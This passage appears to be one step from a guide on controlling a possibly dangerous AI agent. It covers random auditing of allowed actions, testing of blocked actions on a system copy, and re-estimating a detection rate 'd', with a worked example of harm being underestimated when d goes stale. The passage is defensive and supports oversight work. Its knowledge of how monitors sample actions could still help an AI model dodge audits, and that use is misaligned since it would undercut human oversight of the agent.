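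6. **Keep random checks running.** Auditors continue to check a small random share of all allowed actions, including the ones the model trusts most, and test some blocked actions on a copy of the system. The developer estimates d again whenever the agent, the monitoring or the amount of human review changes. If d fell from 10% to 5% and the developer kept dividing by 10%, the estimated harm rate would drop from 6% to 3% even though the agent was as dangerous as before.
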